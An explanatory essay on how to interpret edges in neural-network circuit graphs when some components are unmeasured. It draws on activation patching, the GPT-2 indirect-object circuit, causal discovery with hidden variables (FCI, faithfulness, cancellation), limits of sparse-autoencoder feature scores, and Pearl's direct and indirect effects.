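# When to trust the edges of a neural-network circuit if some components are unmeasured

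## What an edge in a neural network's causal graph claims

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by the computations inside it. The explanation is usually a graph. Its nodes are components, which are parts of the network that the researcher treats as single units, such as an attention head, a neuron or a whole layer. An edge from component A to component B means that A causally influences B. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph that is responsible for some behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name.

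Causal claims about neural networks should be easier to check than most causal claims. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) contrasts networks with weather, brains and economies, because a researcher can read and set every internal value of a network exactly. An epidemiologist may have no record of whether a patient smoked. But a network's full graph is far too large to understand, so researchers build a smaller one from the nodes they think matter most. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) surveys the many kinds of node they have tried. The omitted components still run, so an edge between A and B in the smaller graph may represent a direct connection, a route through an omitted component, or no causal link at all.

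### The transformer as a graph

Most of the relevant circuits come from transformers, the architecture of GPT-2 and the larger language models that followed it. A transformer turns each token of its input (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small feed-forward network. The attention part consists of several parallel heads, which move information between token positions. The MLP then transforms the information already at each position. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into logits, one score for every possible next token.

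Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how these parts communicate. No head or MLP hands its output to a particular successor. Each one adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and takes its input from that same total. At a given token position, the input of a component B is

$$x_B = x_0 + \sum_{A \text{ before } B} o_A$$

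where $x_0$ is the token's original vector and $o_A$ is the output of an earlier component A. (A normalisation step rescales the total before B reads it; the formula leaves that out.) If the matrix $W_O^A$ writes A's result into the stream and $W_I^B$ reads B's input out of it, then the product $W_I^B W_O^A$ describes how much of what A writes B picks up. Elhage and colleagues call this product the virtual weights between the two, and it exists however many layers lie between them.

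GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so there are 9,504 pairs in which one head sits in an earlier layer than the other. The residual stream connects every one of these pairs, so an edge between two heads is a discovery only if something relevant to the behaviour travels along it, and that signal can be small. *Talking Heads* traced a mechanism in which earlier layers write into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read from them; one such subspace in GPT-2 has three dimensions.

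The same design also lets information bypass every component. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, point out that the stream carries earlier outputs past any head a researcher might alter, and that other heads in the same layer provide further routes. Suppose M lies between A and B. A change in A reaches B both through M and around it, so B's response does not by itself show which route carried the effect.

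### Interventions on a network

Researchers intervene on a network to find the connections that matter. They overwrite an internal value during a run, let the rest of the network compute as usual, and compare the result with an untouched run. The most common version is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the network on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one component's activation with the saved value. If the logits shift from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark.

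The clean input is the prompt that elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted input is a matched prompt that does not. Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run to test whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results, and both depend on the pair of prompts. For example, if an Italian sentence about the Colosseum replaces the Louvre prompt, patching locates the language of the prompt instead of the landmark. Ablation is the general term for removing a component's information by setting its output to zero, to an average over many inputs, or to its value on another input.

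Patching a component provides less evidence about edges than about nodes, because it also alters everything downstream that depends on that component. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two arrangements. In one, A affects C only through B. In the other, A affects C directly, while B also reads A and boosts or dampens the signal. Ordinary component patching gives the same results for both. Distinguishing them requires path patching, which replaces A's contribution only along chosen routes.

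### The indirect object task in GPT-2 small

Much of the evidence about edges comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). Each prompt contains two names, one of which occurs twice, and the model should predict the other. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be followed by "Mary". Wang and colleagues built prompts from 15 templates and ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 of them. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

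For contrast, they filled the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats, and ablated components by replacing their activations with averages over these altered prompts. Averages over the ordinary prompts would still carry the information that a name repeats, which the ablation is meant to remove, because every ordinary prompt repeats one.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and found 26 heads in seven groups. In each head's label, the first number is its layer and the second is its position in that layer, both counted from zero.

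| Group | Heads | Role in the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal its position |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the next token, "went" |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", pass that signal on and turn the name movers away from "John" |
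| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are gone |

The "S" stands for the subject of the second clause, here John. The backup group is an example of self-repair: when one component is ablated, others change in ways that offset its loss.

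In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this circuit the closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic language model, because people found it by hand, ablated whole groups of heads as well as single ones, and described every group's function down to the token position. But the circuit was still inferred from GPT-2 small, so agreement with it is weaker evidence than agreement with wiring that somebody built on purpose. The clean division into groups may also be peculiar to this case, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn against assuming it for other models and tasks.

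### "Direct" depends on the list of nodes

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the standard way to measure a direct effect, which is to change the cause while holding constant all the variables between it and the effect. In a chain A → M → B, changing A while holding M constant does not change B, so A has no direct effect on B. If we leave M off the list of nodes, we no longer hold it constant, so changing A changes B and the graph gains an edge A → B.

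Geiger and colleagues call this removal marginalization. It links the parents of the deleted variable straight to its children. One of their examples is a small network that returns the larger of two positive numbers. Three hidden units compute

$$Y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(X_1-X_2),\quad Y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(X_2-X_1),\quad Y_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(X_1+X_2)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the output is $Z=\tfrac12(Y_1+Y_2+Y_3)$. For inputs 3 and 5 the hidden units hold 0, 2 and 8, and $Z$ is 5. No wire runs from $X_1$ to $Z$: with all three hidden units held fixed, raising $X_1$ from 3 to 4 leaves $Z$ at 5. Delete $Y_3$ from the list, however, and the output becomes $Z=\tfrac12(Y_1+Y_2+X_1+X_2)$. Holding the two remaining hidden units fixed and raising $X_1$ to 4 now moves $Z$ to 5.5. The reduced graph has an edge from $X_1$ to $Z$, and the edge predicts this experiment correctly. It is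 true of the reduced graph and false of the wiring.

In every field, whether an effect counts as direct depends on which mediators are considered. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) defines a direct effect relative to a chosen set of mediators and notes that variables outside that set may still carry the effect. *Methods of Causal Inference in Physics Education Research* (2021) adds that any direct effect becomes indirect once enough mediators are recorded, and that indirect effects are just as real.

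With people or economies, there may always be another mediator to record. A network has a finite number of operations, so the search for mediators eventually ends. For that end point, Geiger and colleagues define A as a parent of B if changing A alone changes B at some setting of all the other variables. This definition still depends on what counts as a variable. If the residual stream after each layer were a node, no head would be a parent of any head in a later layer, since everything passes through the stream. By the usual convention, which *Query Circuits* (2025) sets out, only heads and MLPs are nodes, and an edge runs wherever an earlier node's output feeds a later one through the stream.

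### Three claims behind one arrow

A researcher who draws an arrow from A to B may be asserting any of the following.

1. *Influence*: changing A changes B, by whatever route.
2. *Relative directness*: changing A changes B by a route that passes through no other measured node, though it may pass through components that are not nodes.
3. *Direct reading*: B itself takes up A's output from the residual stream, with no component in between.

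An edge from A to B can mean three things, and each needs a different experiment. It can mean that A influences B, which we test by patching A and checking whether B changes. It can mean that A is direct relative to the measured nodes, so that it affects B by a path that avoids the others. We test this by patching A while holding all the other measured nodes at the values they had before the patch. Or it can mean that B reads A directly, which we test by patching A while holding everything between them fixed, measured or not, so that only A's own term in B's input changes.

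In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, an edge between two attention heads means that one influences the other along a path that passes through no other head, though it may pass through MLPs. Wang and colleagues state this in their definition of a direct path, but a reader who sees only the diagram could easily think that the second head reads the first head's output directly. According to their account, previous-token head 4.11 influences name mover head 9.9 through the induction and S-inhibition heads, and they draw no edge between the two. They do draw an edge from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. To test it, they altered what an S-inhibition head sends along paths through residual connections and MLPs, and blocked the paths through other heads. This test supports an influence that bypasses other heads, but it doesn't establish that name mover 9.9 reads the output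 of S-inhibition head 7.9 directly, because the MLPs of layers 7 and 8 lie between them and were free to respond.

They also scored each path by its effect on the final logit difference, not by how much it changed the receiving head. A path that carried information to head 9.9 without affecting the logit difference would have scored zero.

If B reads A's output directly, the other two claims usually follow, except when another component cancels that output. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads clear the residual stream by reading what an earlier component wrote and adding its negative. If such a component sits between A and B, B reads both A's output and its negative, so changing A may not change B.

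Direct reading can also be defined too weakly to be useful. Under the parent definition, A has to matter to B at only one setting, and virtual weights between two heads are unlikely to be exactly zero, so nearly all of the 9,504 pairs would qualify. The version worth testing is how much of B's response, on the prompts in question, comes from reading A.

### Four ways to go unmeasured

A part of the computation is unmeasured if it is not a node of the graph or if a particular experiment keeps it from responding, even though the researcher could read its value at any time. This can happen in four ways, which affect the edges differently.

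The unmeasured component may lie outside the candidate set. Wang and colleagues considered only attention heads, because only heads move information between token positions. Ablating any one MLP after the first barely hurt performance on the task, but ablating all of them after the first took the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so the network preferred the wrong name. The MLPs therefore matter to the task, yet none of them is a node. They keep running while the researcher tests the heads, and whatever they pass along is attributed to an edge between heads. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, still search only among attention heads, in models up to Llama-3.1-8B.

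A learned dictionary may miss part of an activation. Human-interpretable directions in activation space often do not line up with single neurons, so researchers train a separate module, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite an activation as a sum of learned features, which they use as nodes. Mueller and colleagues stress that this module is added to the network rather than native to it. Any difference between the sum and the real activation belongs to no feature. Some graphs collect this difference in an error node. If a graph leaves it out, an edge between two features may stand for an effect that passes through it without the graph showing this.

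The method may freeze a component that lies between A and B. Path patching keeps the other heads at the values they had before the intervention, which blocks indirect routes through them. *Slaying the Hydra* does something similar to a random selection of downstream heads, so that backups cannot compensate for a patched component. A frozen component cannot carry A's influence, so the edge from A to B excludes any effect through it, whereas the edge includes effects through an MLP that is omitted from the graph but not frozen. The experiment therefore describes a network with some of its parts held fixed. If head M normally amplifies or cancels what A sends to B, the frozen run will not show it, even when M appears as a node in the finished graph.

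A researcher may also prune a component because its score fell below a threshold. The eight backup name movers, for example, are the heads outside the other groups whose effect exceeded 2% after Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers. They call the choice arbitrary and report that the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour. This is reassuring about the circuit as a whole, but much less so about a single edge, which could depend on a discarded head. A head's score also depends on the route through which its effect is measured. When Wang and colleagues looked for heads that feed the S-inhibition heads' values (the content those heads copy), they found four. When they looked at the keys (which help determine where those heads attend), they found three more, heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which a search through values alone would have missed.

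An omitted component can also make an edge appear between A and B when A has no influence on B. The first MLP in GPT-2 small writes to the residual stream, which every head in the later layers reads, and ablating this MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference. In a graph of heads, it may be a hidden common cause, an unmeasured variable that moves two measured ones together. Two heads may rise and fall together across a thousand prompts because both read that MLP's output. Recordings of the two heads cannot distinguish this from a real edge, but patching the earlier head can, because the patch leaves the first MLP unchanged.

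## What can be inferred about edges when variables are hidden

Researchers who study patients or economies usually cannot patch variables, and their recordings often omit important ones. Causal discovery is the field that tries to recover a causal graph from such data. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) starts from the problem that a direct effect, a hidden common cause and feedback can all produce the same joint distribution. More data helps to estimate that distribution more precisely, but it doesn't help to choose among explanations that all predict it. Any conclusion about an edge therefore rests on assumptions that link the distribution to the graph.

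### From independence to edges

The classical methods rely on conditional independence. A and B are independent given a set of variables S if, once S is known, learning A doesn't help predict B. The corresponding property of a graph is d-separation. S d-separates A and B if it blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows on the path point. A node on a path is a collider if both neighbouring arrows on the path point into it, as with M in A → M ← B. S blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and S contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants.

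Conditioning on a collider creates a dependence between variables that were independent. Suppose A and B are two independent coin tosses, and the collider M records whether they match. Anyone who knows M can work out B from A.

*Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes, 2025) sets out the assumptions that connect d-separation in a causal graph with independence in the data. A set of variables is causally sufficient if it includes every common cause of its members. The causal Markov condition says that each variable in such a set is independent of its non-descendants given its parents, so d-separation implies independence. The causal faithfulness condition is the converse, that every independence in the data comes from d-separation in the graph and none from effects that happen to cancel.

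Even under these assumptions, the direction of some edges remains undetermined. Ni gives the example of a linear chain X → Y → W with Gaussian noise. The graphs X ← Y → W and X ← Y ← W fit the same data equally well, since all three graphs imply that X and W are independent given Y. But X affects W only in the original chain. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and independence tests cannot distinguish them.

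Edge direction is easier to infer in a transformer because the architecture determines it. Within one forward pass, a head in layer 9 cannot influence a head in layer 3. Researchers still have to establish whether an edge exists and what it represents.

### Graphs that allow for hidden variables

Geiger and colleagues delete a variable by linking its parents to its children, which is enough if the variable has no randomness of its own. If it does, its children also share a source of variation, which the graph needs to record. The standard way to do this is latent projection, which keeps only the measured variables. It draws A → B if a directed path runs from A to B either directly or through hidden variables only, and A ↔ B if some hidden variable reaches both A and B along such paths. A pair can have both kinds of edge, but Xu and Zhang (2025) point out in *Design of Experiment for Discovering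 Directed Mixed Graph* that independence tests generally cannot detect the two-headed edge in that case.

In 2002, Richardson and Spirtes proposed a sparser representation, the maximal ancestral graph, which has at most one edge per pair of variables. *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Zhang, 2012) summarises its rules. Two variables share an edge exactly when no set of the other measured variables makes them independent. An arrowhead at B on the edge between A and B means that B is not an ancestor of A, so B does not influence A by any route. A ↔ B means that neither variable influences the other.

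Another type of edge, the plain line A — B, represents selection effects. Zhang takes an example from Chris Meek, in which a randomised trial tests a useless drug whose side effects drive the sicker patients out of the study. The patients who stay on the drug are healthier than the control group, so the drug appears to help. Interpretability researchers select in a similar way when they keep only the prompts that a model answers correctly, because the answer depends on many components. The rest of this section assumes no selection.

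In an ancestral graph, an arrow A → B means that A is an ancestor of B. It does not mean that A acts on B directly, even relative to the measured variables. Here is a case where this matters:

$$M = 2A + U + e_M, \qquad B = 3M + U + e_B$$

where U is a hidden common cause of M and B, and A, U and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. Everything that A does to B goes through M, and M is in the data. Yet a regression of B on M and A gives $B \approx 3.5M - A$. Among cases with the same M, a higher A goes with a lower U, because something has to make up the difference, and a lower U means a lower B. No set of measured variables separates A from B, so the ancestral graph contains the arrow A → B although no such connection exists. Zhang's term for the path responsible, which runs from A into M and back out through U to B, is an inducing path.

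An experimenter can avoid this problem by setting M to a value instead of selecting the cases where M already has it. Setting M removes its dependence on U, and changing A then has no effect on B.

### The FCI algorithm

Fast Causal Inference (FCI) is the best-known algorithm for data with hidden variables. It drops causal sufficiency but keeps the Markov and faithfulness conditions. *A Constraint-Based Algorithm For Causal Discovery with Cycles* (2018) and Zhang's paper between them give the procedure:

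1. Join every pair of variables by an edge with a circle at each end. A circle means that the mark is still open.
2. For each pair, look for a set of other variables that makes the two independent, starting with their neighbours in the current graph. If such a set exists, delete the edge and store the set.
3. Find every triple A, M, C in which M has an edge to both A and C, but A and C have none between them. If M is not in the stored set for A and C, then M is a collider, and both edges get an arrowhead at M.
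4. Search for separating sets again, this time among a wider group of candidates. With hidden variables, the set that separates two variables may include some that are neighbours of neither. Delete further edges and redo step 3.
5. Apply ten orientation rules until none of them changes anything. The first says that if an edge from A has an arrowhead at M, the edge between M and B has a circle at M, and A and B share no edge, then the second edge becomes M → B. Otherwise M would be a collider, and step 3 would have marked it as one.

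The output is a partial ancestral graph, which represents all the ancestral graphs that imply the same independences. It shows an arrowhead or a tail only where all those graphs share it. The collider rule and the first four orientation rules find every shared arrowhead. Zhang added six more rules and proved that the full set also finds every shared tail, provided that the independence tests are always correct.

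| Edge | What it means without selection effects |
|---|---|
| A → B | A influences B by some route, and B does not influence A |
| A ↔ B | Neither influences the other; hidden common causes produce the dependence |
| A ∘→ B | B does not influence A; A may influence B, or a hidden common cause may produce the dependence |
| A ∘–∘ B | No set of measured variables separates A and B, and the marks at both ends are open |
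| No edge | Some set of measured variables makes A and B independent |

FCI can sometimes establish influence from recordings alone, without any experiment. Suppose A and C are independent causes of M, and M causes B. FCI deletes the edge between A and C with an empty separating set, and deletes A–B and C–B with M as the separating set. It then puts arrowheads at M, and the first orientation rule gives M → B, which means that M influences B. FCI returns the same graph if M affects B only through a hidden variable N, because the independences among the four measured variables do not change. If the data contain only two variables, A and B, and they are dependent, FCI returns A ∘–∘ B whatever the true causal structure is.

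Noise and widespread confounding also cause problems for FCI in practice. According to Ramsey and colleagues, FCI tries so many separating sets for each pair of variables that one is likely to pass by chance, which deletes a real edge. *Learning and scoring Gaussian latent variable causal models with unknown additive interventions* (Taeb, Gamella and colleagues, 2024) notes that when one hidden variable influences many measured ones, the ancestral graph becomes dense and many of its edges get no direction. A graph of the heads in GPT-2 small is likely to have this problem if it leaves out the first MLP.

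### What setting A reveals

Consider a system with one mediator and no hidden common cause:

$$M = 2A + e_M, \qquad B = 3M + A + e_B$$

Raising A by 1 raises M by 2, which adds 6 to B. The direct term adds another 1, so the total effect is 7. If the experimenter holds M fixed while raising A by 1, B rises only by the direct effect of 1.

If M is hidden, we can substitute the first equation into the second to get $B = 7A + (3e_M + e_B)$. A system with no mediator, in which A acts on B directly with weight 7, would produce the same recordings of A and B if its noise had the same distribution as the term in brackets. In both systems, setting A has the same effect on B, and setting B has no effect on A. Experiments on A and B alone therefore can't distinguish a direct effect of 1 plus a mediated effect of 6 from any other split that adds up to 7, including one with a direct effect of 0.

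A hidden common cause can make two variables correlate even when neither affects the other. Let $A = U + e_A$ and $B = U + e_B$, where $U$, $e_A$ and $e_B$ are independent and have variance 1. The correlation between A and B is 0.5, but setting A doesn't change B, because the intervention replaces whatever normally determines A. A can also affect B while sharing a hidden cause with it. If $B = 7A + U + e_B$, a regression of B on A gives a slope of 7.5, while setting A moves B by 7 per unit. This difference reveals the common cause. Xu and Zhang call this comparison a do-see test, and it finds the two-headed edges that independence tests miss.

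Intervening on A therefore removes confounding between A and B, but it leaves direct and mediated effects mixed together, because the change in A spreads along every route at once. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, give the general form of the problem. Experiments that set one variable at a time cannot distinguish A → B → C from the same graph with an extra edge A → C. In both, setting A changes B and C, and setting B changes C. Telling them apart takes an experiment that sets A and B together, which can be compared with one that sets B alone, or else a test of whether A and C are independent given B. Either way, the mediator has to be on the list of variables. (If the effect of A depends on the state of M, even the split into direct and indirect parts needs a more careful definition.)

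### When effects cancel

If the direct weight in the linear example is −6 instead of 1, the direct effect exactly cancels the mediated effect of 6, and B reduces to $3e_M + e_B$, which does not contain A. A and B are then independent in recordings, and setting A does not change B. No experiment on A and B alone can detect the direct edge from A to B, even though its weight is −6.

Adding M to the recordings makes FCI's output worse. Because of the cancellation, FCI finds A and B independent with nothing held fixed, so it deletes the true edge between them and stores an empty separating set. A and B each still depend on M, and M is not in the stored set, so step 3 makes M a collider and returns A ∘→ M ←∘ B. In the edge between M and B, the arrowhead at M means that M does not influence B, but it does, with weight 3. An experiment that sets both A and M would detect the deleted edge, because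 raising A by 1 with M held fixed lowers B by 6.

The usual defence of the faithfulness condition is that randomly drawn weights almost never cancel exactly. Mazaheri and colleagues argue that many real systems are not random draws. Cells have compensating pathways that keep one gene's activity steady when another gene fails, and engineers build control systems for the same purpose. Trained networks seem closer to these systems than to random draws, as the backup name movers in the indirect object circuit suggest.

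Near-cancellation is also a problem, and it can be common even where exact cancellation is not. A direct weight of −5.9 gives a total effect of 0.1 and, if A and both noise terms have variance 1, a correlation between A and B of about 0.03. That correlation is about one standard error in a sample of 1,000 cases, so an independence test would usually miss it. Ramsey and colleagues call such systems almost unfaithful.

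### A network has no noise

Every equation so far included a noise term, but a network's forward pass has none because the input determines every activation. The input is therefore a common cause of all components, and recordings of any two heads reflect both any effect of one on the other and the prompt's effect on both. Conditioning on the full input would remove this confounding, but it would also fix each activation at a single value, leaving nothing to correlate.

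Independence tests also become unreliable when variables determine one another exactly. In a noiseless chain from A to M to B, with M = 2A and B = 3M, M is constant given A, and a constant is independent of everything. So M and B are independent given A, even though M is the immediate cause of B. By the same reasoning, A and M are independent given B, and A and B are independent given M. An algorithm that checks every pair against every possible separating set will therefore delete all three edges, even though the three variables are perfectly correlated. The partial correlation, a standard test for linear data, becomes zero divided by zero.

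*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post about choosing between candidate circuits, concludes from this determinism that no faithful graph exists over a network's activations. This seems right for a graph that includes every component, but too strong for a graph of only a few. For example, five of GPT-2 small's 144 heads generally do not determine one another, because the rest of the network adds variation that acts somewhat like noise. But this variation is not independent across heads. The omitted components feed several heads at once, which makes them hidden common causes. Adding more components to the graph reduces this confounding but brings the tests closer to breaking down.

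In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) studied which MLPs contribute to toxic replies in two language models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini. They argued that the topic of a conversation could mislead them because it influences both the question and the toxicity of the answer. To adjust for topic, they used a method from observational statistics, grouping the prompts into three topics and reweighting the data to balance them. After this adjustment, the contributions were spread more evenly over the MLPs, especially in Bloomz.

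The reweighting requires every question to remain possible given any state of the activations. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge that a deterministic network may violate this, and they reduced the questions and activations to 25 dimensions to lessen the problem. This makes the calculation feasible but discards most of the information in the MLPs. The experiments are preliminary because only 7.5% of Bloomz's replies and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's were toxic, and the planned check of masking the identified units had not yet been run. They also estimate an MLP's effect on the output rather than edges between components.

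### What feature scores from recordings can establish

Work with sparse autoencoders relies more on recordings. Researchers often score the learned features by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour across many prompts, then intervene on the highest-scoring ones, either by adding a multiple of the feature's direction (steering) or by ablating the feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that these scores do not in general determine the intervention's effect.

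Write H for the activation, F(H) for the model's output and Δ(H) for the change that the intervention makes to H. To first order, the average effect of the intervention is

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

Let V be the space spanned by the differences between activations that actually occur, and let $x_1$ be one of those activations. Choose any vector ζ perpendicular to V and define a second function

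$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_1)$$

For every activation that occurs, $x - x_1$ lies in V, so the added term is zero and the two functions give identical recordings. Any score computed from the recordings is therefore the same for both. But if an intervention's average change $\bar{u}$ points partly outside V, its effects under the two functions differ by $\bar{u}^\top \zeta$. Since ζ can have any length and point either way, the recordings are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

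Guo and colleagues also give a small example in which an activation has two coordinates that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A linear probe trained on the first coordinate predicts that raising that coordinate by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the real effect is zero. A familiar equivalent in a graph of components is two heads that always fire together when only one of them drives the behaviour.

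Guo and colleagues found a large gap in real models too, testing one autoencoder each for GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic. At the median, steering a feature had only 2.8 to 4.6% of the effect implied by a probe on the feature's activity. When they ablated single features, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe. The probe's figure is below 50% partly because a prediction of zero counted as a miss, and the probe read only the last token position, where many features never fire.

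The proof is strongest when there are few prompts. The experiments compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, so the observed differences spanned at most ten dimensions, and almost all of a typical steering change lay outside them. A larger and more varied set of prompts would cover more directions. The experiments measured effects on the output, but the same construction should work if F were the activation of a later component.

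A researcher with access to the network can use gradients to compute how F responds in directions that no prompt explores. But a gradient is in effect a very small intervention, and it has the same limitation as setting A in the linear example, because it adds up the effects of every route from the feature to the output. It also describes only the response to small changes. At steering strengths five times a feature's highest observed activation, the gradient's prediction failed for most of the features tested.

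### Recovering edges despite hidden variables

Some methods try to reconstruct the hidden variables. *Causal Inference and Causal Discovery with Latent Variables* (Adams, 2024) studies linear systems with unmeasured confounders or mediators and gives two conditions on the graph that are necessary and sufficient for recovering all of it. The linear example with M hidden must violate at least one of them, since a system without M fits the same data. Taeb and colleagues try to recover only the graph among the measured variables, and show that even this is impossible without restrictions on the hidden ones. One version of their approach assumes that there are few hidden variables and that each affects many measured ones. All versions assume that the measured variables do not influence the hidden ones. That assumption fails in a graph of attention heads, because the omitted MLPs take the outputs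 of earlier heads as input.

Other methods use experiments that set many variables at once. Xu and Zhang describe a 2017 procedure by Kocaoglu and colleagues for systems without feedback. It first recovers the arrows among the measured variables, then looks for hidden common causes, using independence tests for pairs without an arrow between them and do-see tests for pairs with one. Xu and Zhang extend the approach to systems with feedback, where it recovers everything except a hidden common cause of two variables that also influence each other. These designs solve the confounding problem but don't reveal unmeasured mediators, so each recovered arrow is direct only relative to the measured variables.

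These experimental designs can be very demanding outside computer science. Xu and Zhang's unrestricted version may set n − 1 of n variables in a single experiment, and *Intervention Efficient Algorithms for Approximate Learning of Causal Graphs* (2020) notes that earlier designs for systems with hidden variables often need experiments of similar size. A biologist cannot easily knock out thousands of genes at once, but overwriting 143 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small takes one modified forward pass.

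Even when every node is measured, it matters which nodes the experimenter intervenes on. Vizuete and Hendrickx (2025), in *Path-Based Conditions for the Identifiability of Non-additive Nonlinear Networks with Full Measurements*, ask which nodes an experimenter must drive to work out what each node computes when the wiring is known. For networks without cycles, it is enough that, for each node, paths with no node in common lead from the driven nodes to all its inputs. The linear example without noise, in which B reads both A and M, shows why. If the experimenter drives only A, M always equals 2A, so any pair of weights with $w_A + 2w_M = 7$ fits the data. Driving M as well determines both weights.

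Mazaheri and colleagues use this idea in a discovery method that needs no independence tests. The experimenter first sets each variable alone and records which others change. Wherever a chain of such changes leads from one variable to another, the experimenter adds a candidate edge, so the candidates include every indirect influence. For each candidate A → B, the experimenter then holds B's other candidate parents fixed, changes A, and deletes the edge if B does not change. In the cancelling example, setting A changes M and setting M changes B, so A → B becomes a candidate even though A has no total effect on B. With M held fixed, changing A changes B by −6, so the edge stays.

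Mazaheri and colleagues' method replaces the faithfulness condition with a weaker assumption. If a single edge is the only open route from A to B, either because no other route exists or because the experimenter has blocked the others, then a change in A must affect B. They tested the method on random synthetic graphs with 10 nodes and about 25 edges. With strong interventions and no limit on how many variables an experiment could set, it made about 4 edge errors per graph. On graphs with cancelling paths, it recovered most of the structure, while two methods that use independence tests made 15 to 19 errors. However, it could request extra experiments that the other two did not get.

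The procedure assumes that no hidden common causes exist, and its extension to ancestral graphs is left for later work. The number of experiments would be manageable for a transformer. For the heads of GPT-2 small, the procedure would need 144 single interventions and at most 9,504 further ones, each repeated over a set of prompts. Weak connections are a bigger problem. In a linear system, the procedure can detect every edge only if every edge weight is at least as large as the detection threshold. The residual stream connects nearly every pair of heads in different layers, often very weakly. A threshold low enough to detect all these connections would return an almost complete graph, and any higher threshold would break the assumption behind the method's guarantee.

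## How direct, indirect and interaction effects are defined and separated

In the linear examples so far, A had the same direct effect on B at every value of M. Few parts of a transformer work that way. For example, an attention head multiplies the content it copies by a weight that other components influence, so a change in the content may matter a lot when the weight is high and hardly at all when it is near zero. An experimenter who holds M constant therefore has to choose a value for it, and which direct effect they measure depends on that choice.

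### Four effects

Take a reference value $a'$ of A and a changed value $a$. Let $M(a)$ be the value that M takes when we set A to $a$, and let $B(a,m)$ be the value of B when we set A to $a$ and M to $m$. If we set only A, M follows, so $B(a) = B(a, M(a))$. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over cases, which may be patients or prompts, the standard definitions are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= \mathbb{E}[B(a)] - \mathbb{E}[B(a')] \\
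\text{controlled direct effect at } m &= \mathbb{E}[B(a,m)] - \mathbb{E}[B(a',m)] \\
\text{natural direct effect} &= \mathbb{E}[B(a,M(a'))] - \mathbb{E}[B(a')] \\
\text{natural indirect effect} &= \mathbb{E}[B(a',M(a))] - \mathbb{E}[B(a')]
\end{aligned}
$$

The controlled direct effect is the effect of A on B when M is fixed at the same value in every case. The natural direct effect is the effect of A on B when M keeps, in each case, the value it would have had without the change in A. The natural indirect effect is the change in B when A stays at its reference value and M is set to the value it would have had if A had changed. There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding variables constant cannot block a direct edge from A to B.

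Pearl illustrates the difference with a drug that causes headaches. One patient takes aspirin if and only if he gets the drug, and the drug cures him only together with aspirin. The total effect of the drug on him is 1. The controlled direct effect is 1 if we make him take aspirin and 0 if we prevent it. His natural direct effect is 0, because he would take no aspirin without the drug, and the drug would not cure him without aspirin. His natural indirect effect is also 0, because aspirin alone does not cure him.

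So the direct and indirect effects add up to 0, while the total effect is 1. In linear systems, they add up to the total effect (1 + 6 = 7 in the earlier example). Pearl shows that in general the total effect equals the natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change. Here, that direct effect comes from withdrawing the drug from the treated patient but leaving him the aspirin. He loses the cure, an effect of −1, so the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1.

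Controlled and natural direct effects are useful for different practical questions. If the manufacturer removes the drug's headache side effect, some people will still take aspirin for other reasons. The natural direct effect predicts the result of this change, because it removes the drug's influence on aspirin intake without setting anyone's dose. A controlled direct effect does not, because it holds everyone's aspirin intake at one fixed dose. Pearl concludes that choosing which signals a mechanism receives is more fundamental to causation than setting the mechanism's output.

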